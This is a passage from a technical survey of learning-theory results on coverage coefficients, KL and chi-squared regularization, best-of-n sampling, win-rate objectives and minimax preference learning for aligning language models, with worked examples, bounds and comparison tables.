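Here $\pi_\gamma$ is the best policy for some unknown blend $\gamma\hat r + (1-\gamma)r^*$ of the learned and true rewards. Earlier proofs had to assume that the base model covered $\pi_\gamma$ for every possible blend, because if $\hat r$ is too high for some response, $\pi_\gamma$ could give that response high probability even though the base model almost never produces it.

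Pessimism removes the blend. If the learner marks down its estimates until $\Delta \le 0$ everywhere, then the derivative of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]$ with respect to $\gamma$ is

$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^3] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta]\Big),$$

the covariance of $\Delta^2$ and $\Delta$ divided by $\beta$. For negative numbers a larger value has a smaller square, so the covariance cannot be positive. The average is therefore largest at $\gamma = 0$, where $\pi_\gamma$ is the comparator. The usual pessimism argument bounds the gap by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[-\Delta]$ instead. The KL terms cancel along the way, the curvature is lost, and the rate falls back to $1/\sqrt n$.

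The next step uses coverage to bound the squared error under the comparator $\pi^*$ in terms of the squared error under the base model. As in the analysis of fitted Q-iteration, the change of distribution can multiply the squared error by as much as $C_\infty$, so $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta^2] \le C_\infty\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$.

The chi-squared coefficient $C$ is not enough here, though it was enough for the average error. The rare-set comparator is itself the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.072$ if the rare responses have reward 1 and all others have reward 0. A small error $\delta$ on the rare set then causes a gap of about $0.01\,\delta^2/(2\beta)$, while $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2 = 10^{-8}\delta^2$. The gap is therefore about $C_\infty = 10^6$ times $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/(2\beta)$, whereas $C$ is only 10,001.

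The bound that Zhao and colleagues prove uses a coefficient that also takes account of generalization,

$$D^2_{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sup_{g,h}\frac{(g(x,y)-h(x,y))^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(g-h)^2]}\right],$$

where $g$ and $h$ range over the candidate reward functions. It measures how much two candidates can differ on the comparator's responses when they nearly agree on the data. In one of their examples, the rewards of two common responses determine the reward of a third, rare one. $C_\infty$ can then be as large as one likes while $D^2_{\pi^*}$ stays below 12. If the reward function can be anything at all, $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the sum of the density ratios over all prompts and responses, which would be enormous for text.

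The lower bound is proportional to $C_\infty$. It uses a response with base-model probability $1/C_\infty$ and a reward just high enough that the best policy puts about half its probability on that response. The response appears about $n/C_\infty$ times in $n$ samples, so no learner can reliably detect a reward difference of $\delta = \sqrt{C_\infty/n}$. An error of that size lowers the objective by an amount on the order of $\delta^2/\beta = C_\infty/(\beta n)$. Under a chi-squared penalty, the same error would lower it by only about $1/(\beta n)$, because the policy would give the response little probability either way.

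*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) settles the rate up to logarithms for finite sets of $S$ prompts and $A$ responses. The gap is of order $SAC_\infty/(\beta n)$ when $n$ is above roughly $SAC_\infty/\beta^2$, and $\sqrt{SAC_\infty/n}$ when it is below, so a smaller $\beta$ requires more data before the fast rate begins. The factor $A$ remains even with a weak penalty, because several responses can be equally good. If a third of all responses are tied for best and the base model is uniform, the penalized optimum spreads over all the good responses and has a $C_\infty$ of at most 3, but the learner still has to find out which responses are good.

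Zhao and colleagues ran simulations and a test on MNIST, neither of which involved a language model. The simulations, which used 100 responses described by 20 features, agreed with the theory. The gap under a KL penalty depended on how well the base policy covered the comparator, while the gap under a chi-squared penalty was nearly the same for all three base policies once there were many samples. On MNIST, with handwritten digits as prompts and the ten labels as responses, the effect of coverage faded under both penalties as the data grew, but more slowly under KL.

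### Forward KL

Forward KL punishes a policy for neglecting responses that the base model gives, but hardly for adding new ones. Its best policy has the density ratio

$$w(y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda - r^*(y)},$$

with $\lambda$ just large enough above the highest reward to make the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives that response about 90% of its probability however rare it is under the base model. So unlike the other two penalties, forward KL puts no limit on $C_\infty$, and a coverage assumption has real content.

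Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, obtain the first $1/n$ rates for this penalty. Their argument for reverse KL does not carry over, because the derivative with respect to $\gamma$ no longer has a definite sign. A different argument, which also needs pessimism, gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2\Delta^2].$$

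For finite sets, this means the sample size contains a factor of $C_\infty^2$. It is not known whether the square is necessary, because the matching lower bound uses a uniform base policy and so does not apply to base policies with poor coverage.

### Several decision steps

Appending a token to a text fully determines the next state, so we can treat the whole response as a single action. In a conversation or a task with tools, the next state also depends on chance. Let $C_{\text{occ}}$ be the largest ratio, over all state–action pairs, of how often the penalized optimum visits a pair to how often the data does.

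*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves a $1/n$ rate for a pessimistic form of Q-learning over $H$ steps. Without pessimism the rate is still $1/n$, but the bound gains a factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, which is about 60,000 for $H = \beta = 10$. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) reduces the dependence on the horizon from $H^7$ to $H^3$ in a closely related discounted model, and proves that $H^3$ is necessary. The matching upper bound holds for $\beta \ge 1.4H$. With a penalty this strong, the best policy makes no action more than about twice as likely as the base policy does.

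With deterministic transitions and a total reward of at most $H$, no trajectory is more than $e^{H/\beta}$ times likelier under the penalized optimum than under the base policy. Random transitions can break this limit, but Liu shows that an event with probability $p$ under the optimum still has probability at least $e^{-2.75H/\beta}\,p^{1+6H/\beta}$ under the base policy. For $\beta = 6H$, this bound allows an event that the optimum reaches 1% of the time to have a base-policy probability as low as 0.006%. The bound is enough to learn from base-policy data without any coverage assumption, though the number of samples required grows with a larger power of $1/\varepsilon$. The constants are so large that, at the sample sizes Liu simulates, returning the base policy would satisfy the guarantees.

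The next table collects the results for a gap of $\varepsilon$, leaving out constants and logarithms. $K$ is the number of state–action pairs.

| Penalty and setting | Source | Sufficient samples | Coverage coefficient | Necessary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared and others with $f''\ge\alpha$, reward class | Zhao and colleagues | $\log\mathcal N/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)$ | none | $\log\mathcal N/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)$ |
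| Reverse KL, reward class | Zhao and colleagues | $D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $D^2_{\pi^*}$ above, $C_\infty$ below | $C_\infty\log\mathcal N/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ |
| Reverse KL, finite sets | Ji and colleagues | $SAC_\infty/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ | $C_\infty$ | the same |
| Forward KL, reward class | Zhao and colleagues | $C_\infty D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $C_\infty D^2_{\pi^*}$ | open |
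| Forward KL, finite sets | Zhao and colleagues | $SAC_\infty^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $C_\infty^2$ | $SA/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Reverse KL, $H$ steps | Hao and colleagues | $H^7SAC_{\text{occ}}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ | $C_{\text{occ}}$ | not studied |
| Reverse KL, effective horizon $H$ | Liu | $KC_{\text{occ}}H^3/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for $\beta\ge1.4H$ | $C_{\text{occ}}$ | $KC_{\text{occ}}H^3/(\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ |

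### A fixed penalty and a shrinking one

These fast rates do not contradict the failure of KL regularization for true reward, because $\beta$ is fixed here and has to shrink with $n$ there. For any comparator $\pi$, not only the penalized optimum, the definition of $J_\beta$ gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big] + \beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

More data shrinks the bracketed term but not the last term. With a fixed $\beta$, the learner converges quickly to a policy whose true reward may be well below that of $\pi$.

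For the chi-squared penalty, the right side is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/(2\beta) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(C-1)$, where $C$ is the coefficient of $\pi$. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt{C-1}$ makes the total $\sqrt{C-1}\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, the familiar rate for true reward. Coverage was still present in the comparator's penalty, and it reappears in the bound when true reward is the goal. The rate also returns to $1/\sqrt n$, because $\beta$ is now proportional to $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.

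The same approach does not work for KL without pessimism. Ji and colleagues cite a bound by Wu and colleagues of order $e^{1/\beta}\log\mathcal N/(\beta n)$ for a greedy learner. If $\beta$ shrank like $1/\sqrt n$, the exponential factor would make the bound grow with $n$. The bound is useful only if $\beta$ stays above about $1/\log n$, and then the term $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ falls no faster than $1/\log n$. DPO's regret fell at the same rate in the two-prompt problem.

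Liu gives an example with a single decision in which the greedy learner fails even on the penalized objective. It resembles the earlier bandit with one common response and many rare ones, except that the number of rare actions grows in proportion to $n$. The learner again trusts rare actions that happened to succeed in the data. If $\beta$ is below roughly $H/\log n$, it loses a constant share of the possible reward, even though the density ratios sum to at most 6 over all state–action pairs. Liu's pessimistic algorithm avoids this loss, which the KL penalty alone does not prevent when $\beta$ is small.

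### Sampling from the improving policy

So far, the data have been sampled once, from the base model. A learner that can request new labels can instead sample from its current policy, whose samples cover the target better as the policy approaches it. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this approach for DPO run in rounds. In each round, the learner samples pairs of responses from the latest policy, collects labels and fits a new policy, with the original base model as the reference in the DPO loss throughout.

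The policies here are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a vector of $d$ known features. The KL-penalized optimum $\pi^*$ is assumed to be one of them, with parameter $\theta^*$. A policy $\pi$ covers $\pi^*$ with coefficient $c$ if, in every direction, the variance of the features under $\pi^*$ is at most $c$ times their variance under $\pi$. The local coverage $C_{\text{loc}}(r)$ is the largest coefficient needed by any policy whose parameter lies within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r = 0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$, though it can be much smaller than this bound.

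If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the target and the round has $n$ comparisons, the next policy is within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{a\,C_{\text{loc}}(r_k)}{n}$$

and $a$ depends on the features and the reward scale. A shorter distance means better coverage in the next round, which shortens the distance again. To see the effect, let $C_{\text{loc}}(r) = e^{2r}$, start at distance 3, and make each batch just large enough for the first round to reach distance 1.

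| Round | Coverage coefficient of the new data | Distance, sampling from the latest policy | Distance, all data from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.053 | 0.50 |

With base-model data alone, a distance of 0.053 would take about 360 batches instead of four.

Kim and colleagues prove that offline learning is at a disadvantage. They consider a skewed base model and a family of nearly uniform targets. Every method that learns only from $n$ labelled base-model pairs has a worst-case expected KL divergence from the target of at least order $\min\{C_{\text{loc}}(R)/n,\ 1/d^2\}$, where $R$ is the initial distance. To reach a small distance $r$, offline learning needs on the order of $C_{\text{loc}}(R)/r^2$ comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs about $\max\{R^2/r^2,\ C_{\text{loc}}(R)\log(R/r)\}$.

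On-policy sampling still depends on the base model's coverage at the start, because the first batch comes from the base model and must contain on the order of $C_{\text{loc}}(R)$ comparisons before the policy can start to improve. The analysis also assumes that the labels follow the true preferences. If an AI judge supplies the labels, the policy converges to the judge's preferences, including any mistakes.

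A learner that chooses which responses to test can avoid even the initial dependence on coverage. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that, when the penalty is strong, the total penalized regret over $T$ trials of $A$ possible actions is at most of order $A\log^2T/\beta$, with no coverage coefficient. For text, however, $A$ is the number of possible responses. Kim and colleagues replace $A$ with the number of features $d$. They draw half of each batch from the latest policy and half from a fixed distribution that covers every feature direction well. Two rounds of about $dR^2/r^2$ comparisons are then enough, with distance now measured by its effect on the target policy's responses. Computing the fixed distribution requires solving an optimization problem for every prompt, and sampling from it may require responses that the base model would almost never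 write.

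## Tail measures of coverage and objectives other than expected reward

The chi-squared coefficient summarizes the density ratio in one number, and its optimality results are for expected reward under a reward model with small squared error. Changing the measure or the setting can change the conclusions. On right-or-wrong tasks, the tail of the density ratio determines how far best-of-n falls short. Well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate. If preferences do not come from a reward, covering a single good policy is not enough.

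### The coverage profile and best-of-n

Suppose a perfect checker grades answers as right or wrong, so best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of its draws is right. Chen and colleagues prove that, with on the order of $N$ draws, its success rate falls short of a comparator's by order $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ in the worst case, where $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the probability under the comparator that the density ratio is at least $N$.

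The upper bound follows from rejection sampling. With a perfect checker, best-of-n does at least as well as any other rule that picks from the same draws, including truncated rejection sampling. The success probability of truncated rejection sampling is below the comparator's by at most $E_M \le \mathrm{Cov}_M$ plus a term that becomes negligible once $N$ is several times $M$. The lower bound comes from a task on which the right responses are exactly those with $w \ge N$. On this task, the comparator succeeds with probability $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, while a single base-model draw succeeds with probability at most $\mathrm{Cov}_N/N$. With $N/2$ draws, best-of-n therefore succeeds at most half as often as the comparator. A task whose right answers are more common under the base model would be easier.

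Chen and colleagues use the profile to study pretraining, where the comparator is the distribution of the training data and the base model is the model trained on that data. Suppose 10% of the data's responses to a task are correct. Keeping only those responses raises their density ratios tenfold, so if $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10} = \varepsilon$, best-of-n has an error of order $10\varepsilon$.

A bound on KL gives a bound on the profile. KL is the average of $w\log w - w + 1$ over the base model, which is never negative, and wherever $w \ge N$ this expression is at least $w(\log N - 1)$. Hence, for $N > e$,

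$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)}.$$

The rare-set comparator shows that this bound can be tight. At $N = 10^6$ the bound is $0.128/12.8 = 0.01$, which is exactly the probability of the rare set. For other comparators the bound is very loose. In the earlier example of 200 independent tokens, KL is 4.9 nats and $\log w$ is roughly normal, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ falls to 0.01 when $N$ is about 200,000. The KL bound guarantees a value of 0.01 only once $N$ reaches $10^{213}$.

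### Good coverage despite a large KL

A simple example shows how much the two measures can differ. A data source outputs 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a model estimates $p$ by the share of 1s among $n$ samples. With probability $(1-p)^n$ the samples contain no 1s, so the model gives 1 a probability of zero and KL is infinite. The expected KL and the expected chi-squared coefficient are therefore infinite for every $n$.

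The coverage profile stays small, with $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ at most of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$ for every $N \ge 2$. If $n$ is well above $1/p$, the estimate is very likely at least $p/2$, and the model gives each output at least half the probability the source does. If $n$ is smaller, the model may miss the 1s, but they are only a fraction $p$ of the source's outputs. With $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 examples, the KL has a 37% chance of being infinite, but even then the model misses only 0.1% of the source's outputs.

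Chen and colleagues prove a general version for maximum-likelihood training, assuming that the set $\Pi$ of candidate models contains the data distribution. For a finite set,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n\log N} + \frac{\log\mathcal N(c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N(a)$ is the number of models needed to approximate every candidate's log-probabilities to within $a$. The second term needs only a coarse approximation, which gets coarser as $N$ grows. The bound contains neither the sequence length nor the largest density ratio.

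The proof uses the fact that when a candidate gives a training example $N$ times less probability than the data source does, its log-likelihood falls by $\log N$ relative to the source's. A candidate with many such examples therefore cannot have the highest likelihood. A response to which the candidate gives far too little probability counts once towards the coverage profile, however large the ratio of the two probabilities is, whereas KL adds the logarithm of that ratio, which can grow with the length of the response. For the class of autoregressive models in which KL can be at least $H/(4n)$ for sequences of length $H$, the coverage bound depends on $H$ only logarithmically.

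Their experiments trained transformers to find paths through layered graphs. The training paths followed rules that depended on the whole graph, so imitating them was harder than finding a valid path. During training, KL kept falling while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. Across checkpoints, the two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small $N$, but the profile predicted it better for large $N$. Unlike the final KL, the final coverage profile did not depend on path length.

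The coverage profile could be computed on this synthetic task because the data distribution was known. That isn't possible for ordinary text, but a developer can still compare checkpoints using the proposed tournament. Each checkpoint's score is the largest share of validation examples to which any one other checkpoint assigns at least $N$ times as much probability, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score. On the graph task, the selected checkpoint had a higher pass@N than the one with the lowest KL. The tournament can't detect responses that every checkpoint misses.

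The profile can also be too strict, since it treats differently worded solutions as different responses. A base model that reaches the right answer by unfamiliar reasoning may appear to have poor coverage. When only the answer matters, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of final answers instead. Their proof that coverage is necessary concerns best-of-n, so they leave open exactly what coverage reinforcement learning needs.

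### Win rate and pairwise error

For open-ended tasks, developers often report how frequently people or an AI judge prefer a model's responses to those of another model. Sriraman and Block take this as the objective. With the base model as the opponent, the win rate of a policy is

$$R(\pi) = \Pr\big[r^*(y) > r^*(y')\big] + \tfrac12\Pr\big[r^*(y) = r^*(y')\big], \qquad y\sim\pi,\ \ y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

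Without ties, a policy's win rate against the base model is the average percentile of its responses among base-model samples, so the base model has a win rate of ½. Best-of-$N$ with a perfect ranking has a win rate of $N/(N+1)$. This is already 99% with 99 draws, so searching for rarer responses can add at most one percentage point.

Regret is now the difference in win rate between the comparator and the output. The corresponding measure of reward-model quality is the **pairwise error** $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the rate at which $\hat r$ and $r^*$ rank two base-model responses differently. A reversed order counts as 1, and a tie under only one reward counts as ½.

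Either the pairwise error or the squared error can be large while the other is small. Rescaling the learned reward can make the squared error large without changing the pairwise error. For the opposite case, suppose that 90% of responses have true rewards spread between 0 and 0.005, the rest have a reward of 1, and the reward model adds random noise of $\pm0.01$. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is 0.01, but the noise reverses the order of so many nearly equal responses that $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is about 0.2.

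To carry pairwise error over to another policy, split its density ratio into the part up to some $M$ and the excess. The first part multiplies the error by at most $M$. No disagreement counts for more than 1, so the excess adds at most $E_M$. The win rates of $\pi$ under the learned and true rewards therefore differ by at most

$$M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_M(\pi),$$

where $E_M(\pi)$ is the excess-ratio divergence of $\pi$ from the base model. Best-of-n has no ratio above $N$, so its own error is at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. The rest of the proof compares it with truncated rejection sampling, as for expected reward, and gives a regret of at most order

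$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_N(\pi^*),$$

up to logarithms. If only $C$ is known, then $E_N \le C/(4N)$ and the best choice of $N$ gives $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$. If only $C_\infty$ is known, $N = C_\infty$ gives $C_\infty\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

Keeping the whole curve $E_N$ can give a much better bound. The rare-set comparator and the base model restricted to an event of probability 1/10,001 have the same chi-squared coefficient, about 10,001. With $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} = 10^{-4}$, the formula $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$ gives 1 for both, which guarantees nothing. The sum $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_N$ can be as low as 0.01 for the rare-set comparator, since missing the rare set entirely loses at most that much reward, but it stays close to 1 for the restricted base model.

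### Why best-of-n is optimal for win rate

No algorithm with sample-and-evaluate access can do better in the worst case, up to logarithms. Sriraman and Block's lower bound assumes that the base model's distribution can be divided into events of any probability, which is nearly true of long text. In a simplified instance, the learned reward is constant and so contains no information. The density ratio of the algorithm's output distribution to the base model averages 1 under the base model, so by Markov's inequality it is at most 2 on a set with base-model probability at least 1/2. This set contains a subset $A$ with base-model probability $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm returns an output in $A$ with probability at most $2\varepsilon$.

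Let the true reward be 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, which makes the pairwise error $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. A comparator with ratio $M$ on $A$ then beats the algorithm's win rate by at least

$$\tfrac12(M-2)\,\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $M = 100$, this is 0.049, about half of the $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ in the upper bound.

The number of draws is also close to the minimum. Suppose the reward model is perfect, a fraction $1/M$ of base-model responses are good, and all the others share the lowest reward. The comparator always gives a good response. An algorithm that returns one of $N$ draws gives a good response with probability at most $N/M$, so its regret is at least $\tfrac12(1 - N/M)$. It therefore needs on the order of $M$ draws to make its regret small.

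Best-of-n was suboptimal for expected reward because of rare responses with large gains or errors in reward. These responses have little effect on a percentile, so best-of-n is no longer suboptimal when the objective is a percentile. It can still overoptimize, because $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ still grows with the number of draws.

### A rule that does not degrade with more draws

Sriraman and Block remove this dependence by separating the number of draws from the limit on the density ratio. Their rule draws $N$ responses and returns one at random from the top $\lceil N/M\rceil$ by learned reward. With 10,000 draws and $M = 100$, for instance, it picks among the top 100. In the limit, this is the base model restricted to its top $1/M$ of responses, which also maximizes the learned reward minus $R_{\max}E_M$. The regret is at most of order

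$$E_M(\pi^*) + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac1N,$$

and more draws only help. A developer still has to choose $M$. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where this stability is not needed.

InferenceTimePessimism, the rejection-sampling algorithm with a chi-squared penalty, is also stable in $N$. But they prove that for win rate its target policy can be worse by any factor, even with the best $\beta$. The reason is that the chi-squared penalty depends on the numerical scores. In the following instance, the reward model makes one serious mistake and barely separates good responses from ordinary ones:

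| Response | Base-model probability | True rank | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated | 0.001 | worst | 1 |
| Good | 0.5 | best | 0.00001 |
| Ordinary | 0.499 | middle | 0 |

A policy that always gives a good response has a win rate of 0.75. The quantile rule with $M = 2$ returns a good response 99.8% of the time and has a regret of 0.0015. With the chi-squared penalty, any $\beta$ small enough to exclude ordinary responses puts at least 99.5% of the probability on the overrated response. A larger $\beta$ gives good and ordinary responses almost the same ratio. The regret is at least 0.24 for every $\beta$.

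However, converting learned rewards to percentiles before applying the chi-squared rule fixes the problem in this example. With $\beta = 0.25$, the rule then returns a good response 99.7% of the time. The example is therefore evidence against using raw scores for a goal that depends only on their order, and weaker evidence against the chi-squared penalty itself.

### Is the chi-squared coefficient an artefact of squared error?

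Sriraman and Block regard the chi-squared coefficient as a by-product of using squared error. They find squared error unnatural when a method uses only the order of the scores and people provide only comparisons.

They are right that other error measures lead to other coefficients, but it does not follow that squared error is the wrong measure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels contain information about the size of reward differences, because annotators agree more often when the gap is larger. Maximum-likelihood training uses this information, although it fades for very large gaps. When the reward is, for example, the share of tests that a program passes, reward values have a clear meaning without a preference model.

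Squared error also reflects failures that barely change the win rate. Suppose 99% of base-model responses have true rewards between 0 and 0.001, 0.5% are decent, with reward 0.002, and 0.5% are excellent, with reward 1. The reward model orders everything correctly except that it ranks decent responses above excellent ones, so its pairwise error is only 0.00005. With 1,000 draws, best-of-n returns a decent response more than 99% of the time. Its win rate is within 0.005 of that of a policy that always gives an excellent response, but its expected reward is below 0.01 instead of 1. Any reward model with this ordering has $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ of at least about 0.05. With the always-excellent policy as the comparator, $C = 200$, so $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is at least 0.7 and the squared-error analysis allows for a loss of this kind.

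Sriraman and Block acknowledge the limitation and prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward when rewards are unbounded. The example shows that the difference between the two can be almost as large as possible even when rewards are between 0 and 1. The better error measure therefore depends on whether a much better response should count for more than a slightly better one.

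Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare a model with a strong fixed opponent, not with its own base model. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to any opponent that makes no response more than $L$ times as likely as the base model does, but the reward-error term grows by a factor of $L$. For the quantile rule, the $1/N$ term becomes $\sqrt{M/N}$. $L$ may be enormous when responses are long and the opponent is much stronger, though they suggest that a weaker condition could replace the one on $L$.

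### Preferences that do not come from a reward

A true reward ranks all responses, but a group's preferences may not fit any ranking. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A general preference model therefore specifies only the probability $P^*(y \succ y')$ that people prefer $y$ to $y'$.

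Such a model may have no best response, but it always has a minimax winner, a policy that wins at least half of the time against every opponent. The duality gap measures how far a policy falls short of this:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = 2\max_{\pi'}P^*(\pi'\succ\pi) - 1.$$

A gap of 0.1 means that some opponent wins 55% of the time.

Coverage of the minimax winner is not enough to find it. Suppose that the base model gives responses a and b half of the time each and never gives c. People are evenly split between a and b. There are two possibilities for c:

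| Comparison | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 50% | 50% |
| c against a | c wins 100% | a wins 75% |
| c against b | b wins 75% | c wins 100% |

Always answering b is a minimax winner in the first world, and always answering a is one in the second. Both policies have $C = C_\infty = 2$, but no number of base-model comparisons can distinguish the two worlds. A learner that mixes a and b evenly loses to c 62.5% of the time in either world. Its best choice is to give all three responses equal probability, but an opponent can still win 58% of the time, a gap of 1/6.

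With a reward, a response's value doesn't depend on what it is compared against, so it is enough for a learner to match a well-covered comparator. Without one, the learner must also know how its policy fares against opponents that the base model may never produce. An iterative version of χPO partly solves this problem. With $n$ comparisons, its gap is of order $C/\sqrt n$, plus whatever an opponent can gain by having a chi-squared divergence above $C$. The guarantee is useful if a nearly best opponent is always well covered.

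Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, study the same problem without training. Their Best-of-Nash algorithm draws $N$ responses, asks a learned preference model $\hat P$ about every pair, and finds the minimax winner among the $N$ responses by linear programming. It then samples its answer from that winner. Let $\varepsilon_P$ be the root mean squared error of $\hat P$ on pairs of base-model responses, and let

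$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \frac{1}{\min_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

be the largest chi-squared coefficient of any policy. With at least $4C_{\text{uni}}\log(2/\varepsilon_P)$ draws, the duality gap is at most $3\,\varepsilon_P\,C_{\text{uni}}$.

The dependence on coverage is linear because two policies now differ from the base model. The density ratio of a pair of responses is the product of the two policies' ratios, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the average preference error on pairs from $\pi$ and $\pi'$ is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi C_{\pi'}}\;\varepsilon_P$. Since the opponent can be any policy, both coefficients can be as large as $C_{\text{uni}}$.

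The linear rate is unavoidable when the base model is uniform over $K$ responses and $\varepsilon_P$ is at most $\sqrt2/(3K)$. In the example that establishes this, the learned preferences slightly favour one response over all the others. Under the true preferences, either that response wins or one particular rival narrowly beats it, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases. The gap is at least $\varepsilon_P C_{\text{uni}}/(2\sqrt2)$. With 100 equally likely responses and $\varepsilon_P = 0.001$, the upper bound is 0.3 and the lower bound is 0.035. With the same error and coefficient, the rate for rewards, $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, would be 0.01.

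These guarantees are vacuous for free text because $C_{\text{uni}}$ is at least the number of possible responses, and both the gap and the required number of draws grow in proportion to it. The theory could apply when there are only a few distinct answers.

Hosseini and colleagues measured win rates against fixed reference answers instead of the duality gap, so their experiments do not test the theory directly. With 64 draws from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on TL;DR summaries and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Each dataset had 100 prompts, so the standard error is up to about 5 points. A self-play algorithm that needs less computation and has a similar guarantee did about as well.

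### Several attempts at one problem

If a user can check answers, a model may submit $k$ of them and be judged only on the best one. Di and colleagues show that in this setting majority voting has constant regret in the worst case, even with a perfect reward model, because several wrong answers may all be more common than the right one. Best-of-n, which submits the $k$ highest-scoring answers out of $N$ draws, can have regret of order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/k}$, so drawing too many answers can still increase regret.

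Their Best-of-Majority algorithm combines the two. It draws $N$ responses, discards every answer whose share of the draws is below a threshold, and submits the $k$ remaining answers with the highest learned rewards. With a threshold of $3/(4C)$ and on the order of $C$ draws, up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{k}},$$

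where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the reward model's error on the best response. This rate, including the $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ term, matches their lower bound.

The coefficient they write as $C^*$ is defined as the chi-squared coefficient, but it equals $C_\infty$ in their problems with a unique best response. We therefore cannot tell from the result which of the two coefficients matters with several attempts.

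The gain from a larger $k$ comes from the filter. With high probability, every answer that survives it has a base-model probability of at least $1/(4C)$. If $k$ different answers with at least this probability all had reward errors above $\sqrt{4C\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2/k}$, the mean squared error would exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, so at least one error must be no larger than this bound. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.02$, the bound is 0.4 for one attempt and 0.1 for sixteen.

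The other term doesn't shrink with $k$. If the reward model badly underrates the best response, that response may never be submitted. When only the squared error is controlled, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ can be as large as $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, and extra attempts then do not improve the worst-case rate. The improvement requires a reward model that is unusually accurate on the best response.

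The filter also needs answers that repeat, which full-length texts almost never do. In their math experiments, Di and colleagues grouped responses by final answer and averaged the rewards within each group. On AIME 2024 problems with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, best-of-n tended to get worse as $N$ rose from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-Majority declined little and beat both alternatives from 200 draws upwards. Its advantage was clearest for small $k$, and best-of-n often caught up as $k$ grew.

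The following table sets these results beside the one for expected reward, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Task | Error measure | Coverage measure | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, one answer | $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ | $C$ | $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ |
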